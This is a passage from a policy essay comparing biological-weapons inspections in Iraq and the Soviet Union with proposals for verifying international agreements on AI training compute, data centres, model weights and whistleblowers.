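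Inspectors forced Iraq to make its main admission five weeks before the defection. The defection then prompted Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves, along with more agents and sites.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, however. Iraq had lost a war and wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions. The inspectors could arrive without notice, install cameras and tag equipment, and they also monitored breweries and university laboratories. Even so, international experts concluded in July 1998 that they couldn't verify Iraq's final account of its programme. Kelly saw little prospect of even a remotely similar system for Russia. The import records were also so revealing because Iraq's legitimate needs were tiny. In a country with a large pharmaceutical industry, 39 tonnes of growth media would have been much less conspicuous.

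### The protocol that the United States rejected

Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. Under the draft, governments would have declared certain facilities, accepted visits to them and allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Other governments knew that the United States disliked the text, but Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few expected it to reject the negotiating format as well.

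Wasil and colleagues quote the American ambassador, who objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A country could declare its vaccine factories, pass every visit, and make weapons in a building it wasn't required to declare.

American companies also feared for their secrets, partly because of the trilateral visits. In February 1994 Russian experts visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which had been a weapons plant in the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial information that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's interests, but he writes that its reaction, and later that of the industry's trade association, contributed to the American decision in 2001.

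Together, the two objections form the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors free to search for undeclared sites would also see more company secrets.

There is some evidence that companies can cope with inspections. In March 1994 the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops and which they suspected of making anthrax. With help from government advisers, the company handled the Russian requests comfortably and showed that it had never done banned work at the site. However, the visits to Russia showed that arrangements that let a host restrict access are weak, because a host that is allowed to conceal trade secrets can conceal other things too. Kelly concludes that such arrangements work only when the host cooperates closely.

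Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, argues that American complaints about other countries' violations strengthened the case for verification, because inspectors could have investigated them. Rissanen also criticises what the United States proposed instead in November 2001. International teams could have investigated suspicious outbreaks of disease and alleged attacks, but not suspicious facilities, and the host country would have kept control of the area. Under those rules, a team could have gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979, with the Soviet authorities in charge of the site, but not to Stepnogorsk.

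The ambassador was still partly right about undeclared sites. Inspectors can't visit a place they have never heard of, and in the Soviet Union they needed a defector to tell them where to go. But this is more a reason to combine visits with intelligence and trade records, as UNSCOM did, than to do without them. False reassurance seems to me the more serious worry, since UNSCOM's 1994 report cleared Al Hakam, a plant that had made biological weapons.

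### Two proposals for AI

Two proposals from 2025 try to work out how inspections could operate for AI. Aaron Scher contributed to both, and Peter Barnett worked on the more drastic one as well as the paper with Wasil, so the proposals aren't fully independent of each other or of the argument above.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assess many possible agreements without recommending a particular limit. They think countries couldn't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this view despite assuming conditions that should make verification harder, for instance that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small data centres and that armies will use AI for secret work.

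One proposed design would let a country check a rival's computations without seeing them. Inspectors would first examine the hardware in a data centre and then monitor it for tampering. Security features on the chips, or special devices in the network, would produce a short code for each piece of data, including the model and the program that trained it. Nobody could work out the data from the code, but if anybody altered the data, the code would no longer match. The operator would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the rival countries had built and secured together. Software there would check whether the data matched the code and whether the computation had followed the agreed rules, and would release only the result.

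If this worked, a company in Pfizer's position would have much less to fear from inspections. But nobody has yet shown how to protect a neutral data centre from the best state hackers, or how much the network devices would cost at scale. Harack and colleagues also expect countries to need their own intelligence services to look for undeclared sites. They see little hope of verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work, because the weapons move around and armies won't want anybody examining them.

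*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, from November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anybody from building such AI. Its precedents are mainly nuclear and chemical treaties.

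The draft would first require each country to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities within 120 days. The country would also submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where it had them, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

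The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers had used for some of the leading models of the time. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and officials would get supervised access to the training code and data. It would also ban some research, mainly because better methods would let developers do more with fewer chips. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work to check how operators used the declared chips. Scher and colleagues accept that all this could leak sensitive information.

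For suspected secret sites, the draft provides up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, with access within 24 hours. But every inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council that at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto a complaint about its biological weapons in the Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country can't refuse an inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's own executive council can stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by letting countries use their own intelligence services and by offering whistleblowers asylum, which might make it easier for someone like Pasechnik to come forward.

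Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their inspectors might miss some AI work. They think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 16 chips could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, though it would need two years to reach 10^24. A few researchers with ordinary computers could also work on new kinds of AI without anyone noticing, and a government might run a secret project on chips it had never declared.

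Scher and colleagues don't know how well inspectors could monitor the use of models that already exist. In August 2025 they considered this less urgent, because it wasn't obvious that those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. That view is harder to defend now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. They write that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures.

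## Whether the comparison holds for compute and for model development

### What an agreement would ban

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an inspector at Omutninsk would have had to judge whether a fermenter was there for pesticide or for war. A compute threshold, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is a limit or reporting duty based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If it covers every large run, inspectors don't have to judge what a run is for, because a company that exceeded the limit to build an AI tutor for schoolchildren would break the rule just as an army would.

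Daley starts from a milder rule of the same kind. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this could suit both governments unless one expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, in which case it would have no reason to join.

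Under such a rule, a cheater gains nothing by lying about a run's purpose and has to hide the run or understate its size.

Military AI doesn't need a civilian cover today, because no treaty bans it in general. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies publicized their military customer, whereas Alibek carried a second passport to hide who he worked for. A treaty that banned only military training runs would probably give companies and armies a reason to describe military work as civilian.

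Exemptions can also make a limit on size depend on purpose again. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the compute that AI companies spend on making their models more capable, while exempting some safety research and product development. They want a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to escape it. They admit that the simplest way to do this is to count all of a company's work, and they would rather count too much than too little. Each exemption gives a developer a label it could use for restricted work, much as Vector planned to call its smallpox research "vaccine development".

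### What outsiders can see

A cluster of thousands of AI chips is harder to disguise than a weapons plant was. As Daley points out, it needs a lot of power and cooling, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Outsiders can see the installation but can't tell whether it serves a commercial product, an intelligence agency or an army.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses commercial satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They left out one of the site's three zones because it had so few cooling towers that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings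 in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Coloured "ghosts" in some images showed that cooling fans were turning, and one building seemed to be giving off water vapour. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings were running.

They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips had probably gone into each building. They estimated a total of about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined power of some 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity.

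They could say very little about what the campus is for. They write that it probably serves a diverse set of users, and that Huawei's documents suggest much of it is for training and running large models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data sheet on the site, lists Huawei as the owner of the chips and names no users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

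Judging from overhead images whether Horinger complied with a ban on military purposes would be about as hard as it was at Stepnogorsk. The estimate is a useful start for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs, because it identifies a place where somebody could carry out a very large one.

Outsiders have caught one AI company breaking a simple numerical limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. People could count the turbines without knowing what xAI was training, but they already knew where the site was. The same study finds that satellite images are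 poorly suited to discovering unknown data centres and are most useful for those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones can sit inside ordinary commercial buildings.

Checking a declared run would take more than photographs. Inspectors might need to know how many chips a site had, how the operator had connected them, how heavily they were used and what they were computing. Daley warns that this information would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its compute and which sites did national-security work. So under a threshold, inspectors don't have to judge a run's purpose, but the evidence they collect may still reveal it.

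He expects the problem to be self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

Daley's precedent is the attempt to ban nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a full ban pointed out that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but estimates of how easy it would be depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. The treaty signed that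 year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

Daley wants technical experts from both countries to jointly test monitoring methods, including how much information each one leaks, before negotiators commit. He concedes that nobody has shown that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when a hostile government is looking.

### How long size remains a useful measure

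A limit on the size of training runs is worth enforcing only while governments can infer something from that size about what a model can do. Suppose an agreement covers runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a developer wants to finish one in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed for the arithmetic common in training, the run takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it, the site draws 45 megawatts. This is slightly below the size at which satellite images work best, but it is still a large industrial site. If its chips ran equally well, Horinger could finish the run in about five weeks.

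But training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability would need a thirty-sixth of the compute after two years, or about 900 chips and 1.25 megawatts. The chips would cost about $28 million at 2025 prices, instead of $1 billion. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could find a hidden site with 1,000 chips.

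The estimate rests on a simple model. Ho and colleagues combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on one scale of capability. They assume that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

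The value of k is the weak point in this calculation. Estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, with one Llama family implying fourfold and another twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the family with the highest figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which they couldn't test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an older estimate of threefold a year. The table applies four rates to the same 90-day run.

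| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.25 MW |
| Twentyfold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 80 | 0.1 MW |

At the fiftyfold rate, 13 chips would be enough, and the draft treaty requires registration only above 16. But even at the threefold rate, a site that satellites can probably see becomes one they can easily miss.

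In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a response to similar disclosures by OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of improvement.

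In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. backslashN was referring to a proposal to publish advances in training methods, which assumed that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure said "most". He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would still just catch such a model. But these are an outsider's guesses, because the companies usually keep such figures secret.

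Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect more and smaller sites. Or they could limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set common limits partly by "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan is open to the idea but lists drawbacks. One obvious problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the later stage, when developers teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Outsiders also can't see a model's loss, so another government would have to test the model or trust the company, and the disclosure problem would return.

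The compute needed to reach a given capability is shrinking, and how much this matters depends on what the governments fear. If each mainly fears falling behind the other, large clusters remain worth watching, because a country with better methods can also use them on more chips. If they fear any model above some dangerous level of capability, the compute needed to reach that level will eventually fit in a building that nobody is watching. Daley notes that developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute while it works on a problem, without any new training run to declare.

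### From a civilian model to a military one

Switching a Soviet standby factory to weapons required special buildings and trained officers. Giving an existing AI model a new task may require only new instructions, or some further training on examples of the task. An insurer could use a model to look for damaged crops in satellite photographs, and an air force could use the same model to look for damaged runways. Using it for planning, hacking or intelligence analysis might require almost no changes, but building it into a weapon would take much longer, since the military would have to connect it to sensors and test it.

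The warning time therefore comes before the model exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12. The training run in the example above takes another three months. Copying the trained model takes very little time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. As Daley points out, if an inspectorate discovers a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

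The kind of accounting that exposed Iraq also fails for copies of a model. It detects material that has gone missing, and inspectors can apply it to chips by counting them and checking their serial numbers. But stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few very secure data centres and monitoring those closely. This has to happen before the weights leak, and it can't help with models whose weights have already been published. They also propose connecting chips in small groups, of perhaps 128, that can exchange very little data with other groups. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because that only requires sending short pieces of text, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would give inspectors a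 physical way to distinguish training a model from using one, but not civilian use from military use.

Anyone with a secret copy of a model still needs chips to run it, so monitoring chips would limit how many copies could run at once. This would give some protection against a rival that wants millions of AI workers, but much less against a group that needs one good answer.

Research is harder still to inspect. A better training method may be a short piece of code, or an idea that somebody takes to a new job. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would have international officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work and live, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Its notes cite David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a leading model with a huge compute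 budget. Monitoring so few people might be feasible, though it would greatly restrict their freedom. A secret project could also be tiny compared with the Soviet programme, which had at least 60,000 staff. Better training methods also shrink the clusters a project needs, so research gradually weakens control over clusters, which are the easiest part of AI development to inspect.

### Who might tell

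Pasechnik defected only after Biopreparat had existed for 15 years. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for AI, partly because insiders can confirm things that no instrument on a chip would detect. An insider may know which customer a model is for, or that a small team has found a much cheaper way to train one.

The legal protections enacted or proposed so far mostly don't fit a case like Pasechnik's. California's AI safety law of 2025, SB 53, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect people across the AI industry who report security flaws or violations. Both are designed for cases in which a company has done wrong and the government wants to know about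 it. Pasechnik worked for the government and took its secrets to a rival. Somebody who exposed a secret state AI project to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for espionage, so the asylum in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would matter more to them than any employment law.

Staff could also report violations of a limit on size more easily than violations of a limit on purpose. An engineer on a training run may know as little about its purpose as most of Biopreparat's staff officially did, but would probably know roughly how many chips it was using and for how long. Under a compute threshold, that is enough to report a violation. The report would have to come within months rather than 15 years.

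Companies could also let in outsiders whose job is to report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company to check safety practices and report incidents, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR's experience suggests that what the evaluators could publish would depend heavily on the company's right to redact, and a secret government laboratory wouldn't invite them.

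Potential witnesses may also become scarcer as AI does more of the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that held the weights could try to train the refusal away.
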